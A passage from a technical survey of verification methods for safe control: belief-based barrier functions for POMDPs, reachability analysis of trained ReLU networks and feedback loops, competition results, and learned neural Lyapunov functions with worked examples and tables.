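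### How the cost grows with the number of states

A belief over n states has n − 1 free probabilities, so a uniform grid over beliefs quickly becomes too large as n grows. If every probability must be a multiple of 1/10, there are 11 grid points for 2 states, 92,378 for 10 states and about 20 million for 20 states. Guaranteed accuracy needs a finer grid. For the probability of becoming certain of a target state within T steps, *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) uses a resolution of k = (T + 1)n/ε to keep the error below ε. With 10 states, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, k is 1,100, and a grid of all multiples of 1/k would have about 7 × 10²¹ points.

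SOS programs grow more slowly if the degree of the polynomial is fixed. The unknown in each program is a symmetric matrix. For the non-increase condition with a polynomial of degree d, it has

(n − 1 + d)! / (d! (n − 1)!)

rows. This number grows roughly as n^d. For degree two it is 136 for the 16 hypotheses in the teaching example, 5,050 for 100 states and 500,500 for 1,000 states. A barrier certificate needs one such condition for each action, observation and time step. The invariance condition V(b) ≤ 1 can be cheaper. With a constant multiplier, as in the two-state proof, a polynomial of degree two needs only n rows, although a constant may not be enough for a larger problem.

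Ahmadi and colleagues reduce the computation required by using diagonally dominant SOS programs, which replace the condition on the matrix's eigenvalues with stricter but simpler linear conditions. The stricter conditions can miss certificates that a full SOS program would find. Larger POMDPs may also need a higher degree, which makes the formula above grow much faster.

The number of states alone does not determine how hard a problem is. These are results for HSVI-RP, with a time limit of two hours:

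| Problem | States | Bounds on the probability | Beliefs explored | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuelling, 6 × 6 grid | 208 | 0.672, 0.672 | 387 | 1.4 seconds |
| Refuelling, 8 × 8 grid | 470 | 0.445, 0.446 | 3,700 | 20 seconds |
| Refuelling, 20 × 20 grid | 6,834 | 0.328, 0.999 | 32,000 | 23 minutes |
| Rock collecting | 6,553 | 0.75, 0.75 | 770 | 2.8 seconds |
| Drone avoiding an obstacle | 1,226 | 0.884, 0.957 | 51,000 | 2 hours |

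The rock-collecting problem has about as many states as the largest refuelling problem, but Ho and colleagues solved it after exploring only 770 beliefs. This fits the theory that the reachable beliefs matter more than the full space, although it does not measure the covering number directly. The work can also grow quickly within one family of problems, as it does in the refuelling problems.

### Choosing safe actions from a belief

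The methods of Ahmadi and colleagues check a POMDP or a given policy, whereas a belief control barrier function is used to choose the actions, in the same way that the safe gradient flow corrects a parameter update. Early versions bounded the probability of being unsafe at each moment separately, but these small risks can add up to a large one over a whole trajectory.

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, extend the guarantee to a finite period. A robot represents its belief by N particles, which are guesses about its true state. Between two measurements, the controller tracks how close each particle has come to the unsafe region. It selects the safest (N + 1)(1 − δ) particles, rounded up, and uses a quadratic program to change the intended action as little as possible while satisfying a barrier condition for every selected particle.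 Conformal prediction, a statistical method, then implies that the true state stays safe until the next measurement with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof assumes that the quadratic program always has a solution and that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, which is only approximately true for a finite number of particles. To cover several measurements, it also assumes that a new measurement never makes a safe belief unsafe. The probability of staying safe over M intervals is then at least (1 − δ)^M.

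This bound weakens quickly as measurements accumulate. In one simulated task, a robot finds its position by bumping into walls, with δ = 0.1 and 50 measurements in 10 seconds. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, although the robot stayed safe in 97 of 100 runs with the better settings. Guaranteeing 95 per cent over 50 intervals would require δ to be about 0.001. The formula that Vahs and colleagues give for choosing δ contains an error and yields 0.058, which guarantees only 5 per cent.

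A safety filter can also leave a robot stuck if the robot is too uncertain to move safely. Vahs and colleagues therefore add a belief control Lyapunov function W, which measures how far the robot is from knowing its position well enough. They obtain it by reinforcement learning. Suppose every step before the robot is well localised costs at least 1, and let W be the lowest expected total cost, discounted by γ. The standard equation for optimal costs implies

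expected next W ≤ (W − 1)/γ

The right-hand side is smaller than W whenever W < 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Training only approximates W. In a test with two particles, the learned function decreased as required at only 98.2 per cent of the sampled beliefs outside the goal set, so it is not a proven CLF. All the simulated runs still reached the goal set.

The table shows the share of 100 runs in which the robot reached its goal without entering the unsafe region. In both tasks, the robot first has to move away from the goal to find out where it is.

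| Controller | Light–dark task | Antenna task |
|---|---|---|
| Best tree-search solver | 56% | 0% |
| Steering by the average particle | 51% | 33% |
| The same with the safety filter | 51% | 5% |
| The same with information gathering, no filter | 3% | 40% |
| All three combined | 99% | 95% |

Neither addition works well alone. In the antenna task, the robot with only the safety filter stayed safe in 98 per cent of runs but rarely reached the goal. With only information gathering, it nearly always reached the goal but often crossed the unsafe region on the way.

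The method also ran on a floating robot that located itself by its impacts with walls, using 8,000 particles and updating the safety filter 50 times a second. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of particles, so the method can handle continuous states that a grid or an SOS program could not. But its guarantee is statistical and covers a limited time. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) also proves safety with high probability over a finite period, but derives its barrier from a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which describes the best safety margin the controller can maintain.

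## Reachable outputs of a trained neural network

Once training ends, the weights are fixed and only the input varies. Let N be the trained network and X a set of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. The reachable outputs are

N(X) = { N(x) : x ∈ X }

If an over-approximation of N(X) contains no forbidden output, no input in X can produce one.

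Each layer of a typical network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies an activation function to every component. The usual activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A unit outputs z if its input z stays positive over all of X, and zero if the input stays negative. Unstable units, whose input can have either sign, make the reachable outputs hard to compute.

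### Pushing a set through the layers

The absolute value is a network with two units:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x between −1 and 1, the network's true output range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit by [0, 1] and adds the bounds, which gives [0, 2]. This range is too wide because the method ignores that both units depend on the same x, and an output of 2 would need x to be 1 and −1 at once. Intervals over parameters grow too wide during training for the same reason.

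Linear relaxation keeps track of x. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for any α between 0 and 1

In the example, ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so the output is at most 1. Taking α = 0 for both units gives a lower bound of 0, and the resulting range, [0, 1], is exact. A poor choice of slopes loosens the lower bound. With α = 1 for the first unit and α = 0 for the second, the lower bound is x, which can be as low as −1. The verification tool α,β-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent.

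A zonotope is the set of all points c + e₁g₁ + … + e_k g_k, where c and the g_i are fixed vectors and each e_i ranges over [−1, 1]. A weight matrix maps one zonotope exactly onto another. Each unstable unit adds a new e_i to cover the error from replacing its ReLU with a straight line. With x = e₀, the two units become e₀/2 + 1/4 + e₁/4 and −e₀/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4. Their sum is 1/2 + (e₁ + e₂)/4, which again has the range [0, 1].

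Star sets have the same form, but the coefficients can satisfy any linear inequalities. A tool can then cut a star set in two where a unit's input changes sign and pass both pieces through the unit exactly, but the number of pieces can double at every unstable unit.

### Splitting when the bounds are too loose

Linear relaxation is not always exact. Consider

h(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

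This function is zero except for a triangular peak of height 1 at x = 0, so its range on [−2, 2] is [0, 1]. The upper lines for the first and last terms are 3(x + 2)/4 and (x + 2)/4, which add up to x + 2. The best lower line for ReLU(x) is x/2, and subtracting twice this line from x + 2 gives an upper bound of 2. The best lower bound from such lines is −1. Interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4].

Branch-and-bound splits the problem and bounds each part. It discards the parts that satisfy the specification and keeps splitting the rest. Splitting at x = 0 makes the linear bounds for h exact on both halves. Even interval bounds become exact for the absolute value, because one of its two units is zero on each half. For h, interval bounds still give [−3, 4] after the split, so tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed.

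Splitting the inputs works when there are few of them. A small colour image has 3,072 input values, so for larger networks tools usually split on the sign of a unit's input. Once the sign of every unit's input is fixed, the network is linear on that part and the tool can solve it exactly. Most tools search for a counterexample first, since a single input that violates the property disproves it.

### How hard the exact problem is

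The exact reachability problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear inequalities produces an output that satisfies others. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in that proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

A problem is in NP if a short hint makes a "yes" answer quick to check. The 2017 proof used the input itself as the hint, but did not show that it could always be written with few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLU units are active. Given that list, the network is linear, so a linear program finds a suitable input in polynomial time.

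For the other half of the proof, they encode 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of satisfying a list of three-part logical clauses. If 0 means false and 1 means true, a single unit can test the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃":

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

This is 1 if at least one of the variables is true and 0 otherwise. Further units force the inputs to be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights and biases can take only one negative value, zero and one positive value.

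Therefore, no known algorithm can answer every such question in polynomial time, but a particular trained network may still be easy to verify. Over-approximation methods can run in polynomial time because they may return "unknown". The problem is also solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, although checking every possible set of active units takes twice as much work for each added unit.

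Because the problem is NP-complete, anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but there is no known way to write an equally short safety proof for every safe network.

### What verification tools can handle

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verification tools on cloud machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, against twelve others. In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

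These are some of the 2026 results for α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | up to 35,000 | about 100 seconds | 100 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
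| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The tools have become much faster on the collision-avoidance problems. In 2017 these problems took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved many of them in about two seconds each. Three other tools also solved all the 3-SAT problems, so even networks designed around an NP-complete problem can be easy to verify at this size.

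The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to vary. Transformers also multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and linear bounds are looser for these products than for a ReLU. The selection of problems also affects difficulty, because the organisers of the transformer set had removed those that a simple method could solve.

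Verifiers can be wrong. The tool ACT reported all 200 transformer problems as safe, but this is weak evidence because almost none of the problems have known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. On other problems, ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers. NeuralSAT gave 94 and α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that others can check.

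Training a network to be easier to verify can reduce its accuracy. One of the competition's classifiers for small images classified 57 per cent of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could certify the correct answer for only 35 per cent when every colour value was allowed to change by up to 8/255.

The competition also includes two sentence classifiers meant to help make chatbots safer. One detects users asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier then checks a classifier with about 4,000 parameters on a box around several rewordings of a sentence. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model, and only the rewordings inside the box.

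### A network in a feedback loop

A network that controls a machine affects its own future inputs. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, study systems of the form

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + c, with u(t) = N(x(t))

where x is the state of the machine. The reachable set after t + 1 steps contains every state that one step can produce from the set after t steps. To verify a task, the tool checks that no set along the way overlaps an obstacle and that the last one lies inside the goal.

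Suppose x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and the controller is the network

u = ½ReLU(−x) − ½ReLU(x)

The controller's output u equals −x/2 and the next state is x + u, so the state halves at every step. Starting from anywhere in [−1, 1], it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. If we instead bound u separately from x, u lies between −½ and ½, and the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. Repeating this gives a bound of about ±58 after ten steps. This bound is loose because it includes cases where the controller pushes right when the state is already on the right, which it never does.

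Everett and colleagues avoid this by keeping the bound on u as a function of x. Here u ≤ ¼ − ¾x, so the next state is at most ¼ + ¼x, which is at most ½. By symmetry, the new interval is exactly [−½, ½]. In general, each bound is the maximum of a linear function over the current set, and there is often an explicit formula for it. In 2021 they combined this method with splitting the starting set, which reduced the excess size of the reachable sets fivefold and the computation time 150-fold compared with an earlier method based on semidefinite programming. They also applied their method to a system with 270 states.

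Errors accumulate because each step starts from the previous over-approximation. A wider set makes more units unstable and increases the error at each one. For an input between −r and r, the upper line lies as much as r/2 above the ReLU, so doubling the range doubles the error. The shape of the set can add error even without a network. If a system rotates its state by 45 degrees per step and we enclose the result in an axis-aligned box each time, the box widens by a factor of √2 per step. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Zonotopes avoid this error because a rotated zonotope is still a zonotope.

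### Working backwards

Backward reachability starts from a target set and looks for the states that lead into it. Reversing a neural network controller is usually impossible, because ReLU maps every negative number to zero and the weight matrices may have no inverse. A tool can instead bound the controller's outputs over a region of possible starting states and check where those states lead.

When the target is a goal, the approximate set of starting states must lie inside the true set, so that it contains only states that are certain to reach the goal. When the target is an obstacle, the approximate set must enclose the true set, so that it contains every state that might lead to a collision. Everett and colleagues compute starting states that are guaranteed to reach the target.

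In the example, the starting states that enter [0, 0.4] after one step are those in [0, 0.8]. For x between 0 and 1, the linear bounds place the next state between 0.75x − 0.25 and 0.25x + 0.25. For x between −1 and 0, they place it between 0.25x − 0.25 and 0.75x + 0.25. These bounds prove that starting states in [0.33, 0.6] enter [0, 0.4] and that those outside [−0.33, 0.87] do not. The remaining starting states are undecided until the tool splits the region and tightens the bounds.

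### Closed-loop results in 2026

Verified controllers are much smaller than the image classifiers above. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) tested four tools on 12 control tasks in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. No controller had more than a thousand units or more than five hidden layers. The table gives proof times for three of the tools.

| Task | States | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
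|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 units | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 3 × 64 units | 33 s | 58 min | no proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 units | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| The same, trained on sets | 4 | 2 × 64 units | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 units | no proof | not reported | no proof |

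Much of the computation comes from splitting the starting set into smaller pieces. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 boxes. CORA did not need to split that set because it uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets.

The docking task has only four state variables, but it has remained unsolved for years. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear speed limit. That may not be the only cause, because CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably while simulated trajectories looked stable. JuliaReach found a proof in seven seconds when the range of starting velocities was half as wide. Overall, the tools solved essentially the same tasks as in 2025, although some became faster.

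### What a certificate covers

Each proof covers one trained network, one set of initial states and one model of the system being controlled. Changing the model can reverse the result. For a controller that balances a pendulum, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the angle stays within its limits during the required half-second. A fourth tool, immrax, found a violation with the same network, but it models the network as adjusting the torque continuously, whereas the task specifies an adjustment every 0.05 seconds. None of these results accounts for errors in the pendulum's equations.

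A proof about a trained network's outputs also doesn't show how training behaved. The two-weight network has the same reachable outputs with the weights (2, 1) as with (√2, √2), although gradient flow from (1, 1) can reach only the second pair. Nor does the proof show whether earlier versions of the network were safe or whether someone poisoned the data. If training continues and the weights change, the network needs a new proof.

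### Training with reachable sets

Reachable sets can also guide training. The two controllers for the obstacle task have the same architecture, but one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. This cut CORA's verification time from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds. Such training makes a proof easier to find, but the trained network still needs one.

Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, guarantee safety before training begins. They use the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so that in each region of the state space the controller has the form u = Kx + b. Their method has four steps:

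1. Divide the states into cells, and the possible values of K and b into groups.
2. For each cell and group, compute an over-approximation of the states that the machine can reach in one step.
3. Rule out every group that could lead from a cell into an obstacle. A cell with no group left is itself unsafe, so controllers must avoid it too.
4. Train the network, and project its weights so that K and b stay in a permitted group in every cell.

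Suppose x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), and the state must stay between −1 and 1. In the cell [0.5, 1], with b between −0.1 and 0.1, values of K from −1 to −0.5 can produce a next state as high as 1.1. Values from −1.5 to −1 keep the next state between −0.1 and 0.6. If every cell that the state could enter next also has a safe group, the trainer can permit the range from −1.5 to −1. If a training update produces K = −0.8, the projection moves K back to −1.

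The safe gradient flow also keeps parameters in a safe set, but someone has to supply that set. Sun and Shoukry derive such a set from a model of the machine. If the trainer projects the weights onto this set after every update, the guarantee covers every intermediate controller, whereas a proof about the finished network covers only the final one.

The projection does not guarantee that the controller reaches its goal. Sun and Shoukry use the same graph of cells to choose promising groups, then train a small network for each cell and combine the networks. They must still verify that the combined controller reaches the goal, and retrain some of the small networks if it does not. They demonstrated the method in simulation and on a robotic vehicle.

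The division into cells limits the method to systems with few states. Dividing each of the quadrotor's 12 states into ten intervals would give 10¹² cells. A linear controller for its three inputs has 39 coefficients, and halving each coefficient's range would give about 5 × 10¹¹ groups to check in every cell.

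## Neural controllers with learned Lyapunov functions

Reachable sets usually show where a controlled machine can go within a fixed number of steps. A Lyapunov function can prove that the machine settles at a target, however long that takes, but someone has to find the function. Neural Lyapunov control searches for it by gradient descent, using one network for a candidate controller and another for a candidate control Lyapunov function V. A verifier then either proves that V falls along every trajectory or returns a state where it may not.

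Here V is a function of the state x of the plant (the machine being controlled), such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and not of the networks' weights. A valid V proves that the plant converges under the finished controller, not that training converges. Both networks are trained by gradient descent on a nonconvex loss, usually with no guarantee of reaching a controller and a V that is valid for it.

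### The Lyapunov risk

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train the controller and V on a single loss, the Lyapunov risk. It measures how badly V violates the Lyapunov conditions at N sampled states x_i:

V(0)² + (1/N) Σ ( max{0, −V(x_i)} + max{0, dV/dt at x_i} )

The target state is x = 0. Along the system's trajectories, dV/dt = ∇V(x)·F(x, u(x)), where F is a known model of the plant and u(x) is the controller's output. The risk is zero for every valid V, but it is also zero for the function V = 0, which doesn't prove stability.

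Training from a random controller rarely works. Chang and colleagues therefore start from a linear–quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller that is reliable near the target, where the plant is almost linear. Their trained controllers were almost always linear, so the network's flexibility was used mainly to represent the Lyapunov function V.

### Why zero loss is not a proof

Take the plant dx/dt = x³ + u on the region |x| ≤ 2, with the controller u = −kx and V = x²/2. Then

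dV/dt = x²(x² − k)

Suppose k = 1.5 and the samples are ±0.5 and ±1. The risk is zero because no sample is in the part of the region where the controller fails, but a plant that starts at 1.3 moves away from the target and never returns.

A verifier searches the whole region and might return x = 2, where dV/dt = 10. The learner adds this counterexample to its samples. The loss there falls by 4 for each unit increase in k, so gradient steps of size 0.1 raise k by 0.4 each. After seven steps, k is 4.3 and the loss is zero again. The verifier then finds no counterexample, because x² is below 4.3 at every state in the region, including those never sampled.

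With neural networks the inequality is much harder to check. Chang and colleagues use dReal, an automated solver for nonlinear inequalities over the real numbers. They ask it for a state that satisfies

Σ x_i² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0)

where x_i now stands for the components of x. If dReal reports that no such state exists, the report is reliable. If it returns a state, the violation may be a false alarm caused by its numerical tolerance, but a false alarm only adds a harmless training sample.

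Experiments show the same gap between samples and proofs. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) removed counterexample training from their method and tested it on a cart that balances a pole. All simulated trajectories converged in every run, but no run passed formal verification.

### The region of attraction

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the plant converges to the target. It can be smaller than the region where V has been checked to fall, because a trajectory may leave that region while V is still falling. The usual solution is to take a sublevel set {x : V(x) ≤ β} that lies inside the checked region. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise above β.

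Different functions V can certify very different sets for the same controller. Chang and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that makes V grow more evenly with distance from the target, which gives larger sublevel sets. These are their main results:

| Plant | States | Radius of checked region | Learning | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 6 | 26 s | 0.6 s |
| Vehicle following a circle | 2 | 0.8 | 36 s | 0.2 s |
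| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 0.5 | 100 min | 7.6 min |
| Hovering ducted fan | 6 | not stated | 24 min | 51 s |

Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300 to 600 per cent larger than those from LQR. For the pendulum, a sum-of-squares program certified only an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. The results for the fan and the two-link robot are weaker because the researchers slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

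### The unchecked region around the target

The condition Σ x_i² ≥ ε excludes a small ball around the target from the check, because dV/dt is almost zero there and a solver with limited precision cannot confirm its sign. In the example with k = 4.3, dV/dt at x = 0.001 is about −0.000004. For the pendulum, the excluded ball had a radius of 0.2.

This gap can allow a false certificate to pass the check. An example is the unstable plant dx/dt = x with no controller, where V = 5 − x² for |x| between 0.2 and 2, and V drops smoothly to zero at the target inside the excluded ball. On that range, V is positive and dV/dt = −2x² is negative, so V passes even though every trajectory there moves away from the target. The error appears only when we look for a region of attraction, because no sublevel set that extends beyond the ball stays inside the checked region.

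When Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025) reran earlier methods in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, they found false certificates of this kind, and training often failed. Chang and colleagues' method succeeded on 55 per cent of 150 pendulum variants, or 89 per cent with a loss term that shapes V, and on none of 90 vehicle variants. Lu and colleagues' own method leaves no ball unchecked, but it checks dV/dt on a dense grid, which is not a proof. They also say that their formula for V guarantees V > 0 away from the target, but the term meant to ensure this sums the components of x before squaring, so it is zero at states such as (1, −1).

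Li and colleagues also object that the controller in Chang and colleagues' 2019 method is not guaranteed to apply the exact input that holds the plant at the target. If it doesn't, the plant cannot rest there. In the cubic example, adding an error of 0.1 to the controller's output moves the resting point from 0 to about 0.023.

Their own check requires V to decrease along trajectories wherever c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂. It also requires the velocity to point inwards wherever the set V ≤ c₂ touches the edge of the checked region. If both conditions hold, every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ enters the set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. The check rejects the false certificate above because the velocity at x = 2 points outwards.

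Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2024) close the gap completely in *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* by verifying a quadratic function xᵀPx near the target and a neural one further out. The two certified regions overlap, so the controller can switch from one function to the other, and the plant converges to the target itself.

### Training for larger regions and faster proofs

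V can remain hard to verify even after training removes counterexamples. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains on the verifier's bounds instead. The algorithm divides the region into boxes and computes an upper bound on the violation of the Lyapunov condition in each one. A bound of zero or less proves that the condition holds throughout the box. Training lowers the positive bounds, and the algorithm splits the boxes where they remain positive.

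For a drone flying in a vertical plane, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million during 1.5 hours of training. By the end of training, the bounds proved the condition in 95.6 per cent of them. The verifier α,β-CROWN started from these boxes and finished the proof in 49 seconds. An earlier method based on counterexamples needed 1.1 hours to verify a region one-sixteenth the size. The new region still fills only about 1 per cent of the box that Shi and colleagues searched.

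Li and colleagues use a theorem of Zubov to aim for the largest possible region. Let J(x) be the integral of ‖x‖² over the whole trajectory that starts at x, and let W = 1 − e^(−2J). Under suitable conditions, J grows without limit towards the edge of the region of attraction, so W rises from 0 at the target to 1 at the edge. For the plant dx/dt = −x + x³, which converges from every start with |x| < 1, J = −½ ln(1 − x²), so W = x². A network trained to approximate W can be used to find where the region ends. Li and colleagues sample states on both sides of the estimated edge, then remove counterexamples in a second stage.

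The table compares what the two methods proved. Shi and colleagues treat time as discrete, while Li and colleagues treat it as continuous.

| Plant | States | Method | Result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | Shi and colleagues | convergence | 2.2 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Shi and colleagues | convergence | 2.7 s |
| Planar drone | 6 | Shi and colleagues | convergence | 49 s |
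| Planar drone, state estimated from sensors | 8 | Shi and colleagues | convergence | 48 min |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | Li and colleagues | convergence to a small set | 3.9 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Li and colleagues | convergence to a small set | 21 h |
| Planar drone | 6 | Li and colleagues | one forward invariant set | 58 h |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | Li and colleagues | simulation only | none |

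The continuous-time proofs are slow partly because dV/dt is the product of V's gradient and the plant's velocity, and linear bounds are loose for products. They are still much faster than proofs with dReal, which took about 28 minutes on the same pendulum and returned no answer for the cart and pole. For the 12-state drone, more than a million simulated trajectories converged, but longer searches often found states where V did not decrease.

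A simple V can be enough. Liu and colleagues proved in 10 milliseconds that a quadratic function is a CLF for a pendulum from every starting state. Other researchers had trained a network with 1,545 parameters for the same pendulum and obtained only a local CLF. Liu and colleagues also verified a quadratic CLF for a chain of masses and springs with 12 states in under a second. However, these proofs assume unlimited inputs, whereas the controllers in the table have limited force or torque. A neural function was clearly better on a variant of the Van der Pol oscillator that has no global quadratic CLF.

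### Building conditions into the network

Training can stall when V has more than one local minimum. *PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example V(x) = x² + sin²(πx), which has a minimum at zero, a local maximum at about 0.56 and another local minimum at about 0.90. If the controller moves the state downhill, so that dx/dt = −V′(x), then dV/dt is never positive and the risk is zero at every state, but a plant that starts at 1 settles at about 0.90. A verifier can detect this because dV/dt is zero there instead of negative. Adding that state to the training set does not help, because its risk is already zero.

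PolarNet is a network that cannot have a second valley. It has the form V(x) = ‖Ψ(x)‖², where Ψ is a smooth, invertible network with Ψ(0) = 0. Each layer keeps one part y₁ of its input and changes the other part y₂:

(y₁, y₂) → (y₁, e^(s(y₁)) y₂ + t(y₁))

Here s and t are ordinary networks. Subtracting t(y₁) and dividing by e^(s(y₁)) recovers y₂, so every layer is invertible for any weights. The gradient of V is 2JᵀΨ, where J is now the matrix of derivatives of Ψ. Since J is invertible, the gradient is zero only at the target, where Ψ is zero.

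Zhong and colleagues tested this on a two-state plant designed to trigger the failure. With the network from an earlier method, V developed several minima and some simulated trajectories missed the target. Replacing only that network with PolarNet fixed the problem. The evidence comes from simulation rather than formal proof, and a single minimum in V does not guarantee that the plant moves towards it. The claim that PolarNet is the first architecture with this property is doubtful, because smooth Polyak–Łojasiewicz networks (PLNets), introduced in 2024, have it too.

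A PLNet has the form V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖². Its construction ensures that G stretches every distance by a factor between two chosen constants, μ and ν. Therefore

(μ²/2)‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ (ν²/2)‖x‖²

so V is positive away from the target and grows without limit. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train a PLNet together with a controller for discrete-time plants. Only the decrease condition remains to be checked, which they do by solving a mixed-integer program in each cell of the region. They then extend the certified region outwards, ring by ring, without retraining.

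For a pendulum, the PLNet certified an average area of 821, compared with 324 for a quadratic function and at most 256 for the other networks. The whole process took about four minutes. For a path-following vehicle, the quadratic function did better, with an area of 56 against 24. The proofs again leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, so they do not establish convergence to the target itself.

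The ratio ν/μ limits how elongated a sublevel set can be. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, the furthest point on its edge is at most four times as far from the target as the nearest. In single runs on the pendulum, lowering ν to 1 raised the certified area from 558 to 1,511. Ledesma Martin and Pauli warn that overly strict limits can prevent the network from learning a valid V.

Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, also use a PLNet. Their controller adds a correction resembling Sontag's formula to a linear controller. Let v be the plant's velocity under this controller, n the unit vector along ∇V, and ω(x) > 0 a required speed of descent. The surrogate is an imaginary plant with the velocity

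v̂ = v − max{0, n·v + ω} n

If V already decreases fast enough under the real plant's velocity v, then v̂ equals v. Otherwise the formula changes the velocity just enough that n·v̂ = −ω. V therefore always decreases under the surrogate dynamics. Training minimises the squared difference between v and v̂.

In the cubic example with ω = 1 and k = 1.5, the real velocity at x = 2 is 5, while the surrogate's is −1. With k = 4.3, the real velocity is −0.6, which is still slower than required but makes V fall.

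Pauli and Barreau prove that the real plant converges from every initial state if ‖v − v̂‖ < ω everywhere outside a ball in which the linear part of the controller is known to work. But this inequality is equivalent to n·v < 0, the ordinary decrease condition. The surrogate therefore helps training, but the decrease condition still has to be verified, and they checked it only on a grid.

In simulations of a plant with a cubic term, their controller converged from all 24 starting states, while LQR converged from eight. On a Van der Pol oscillator, one version needed inputs as large as 8,614. Requiring a slower descent far from the target cut the largest input to 28.7 but roughly doubled the settling time.

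| Method | Built into the design | Still to check | Check performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | V is smooth | V(0) = 0, V > 0 and decrease | dReal, outside a small ball |
| Zhong and colleagues | V(0) = 0, V > 0, a single critical point | decrease | simulation |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | V(0) = 0, V > 0, quadratic bounds on V | decrease | mixed-integer programs, outside a small neighbourhood |
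| Pauli and Barreau | the same, plus a single critical point and convergence from close to the target | decrease further away | grid |

### When the plant is unknown

Most of these proofs assume an exact model of the plant. If the model comes from data, V has to fall by a margin large enough to cover the model's errors. Lu and colleagues, following earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, require dV/dt < −b under the learned model, where

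b ≥ M(Kδ + e + K′δ)

M is the largest norm of ∇V, δ is the distance to the nearest data point, and e is the model's error at the data points. K and K′ bound how fast the true and learned dynamics can change, respectively.

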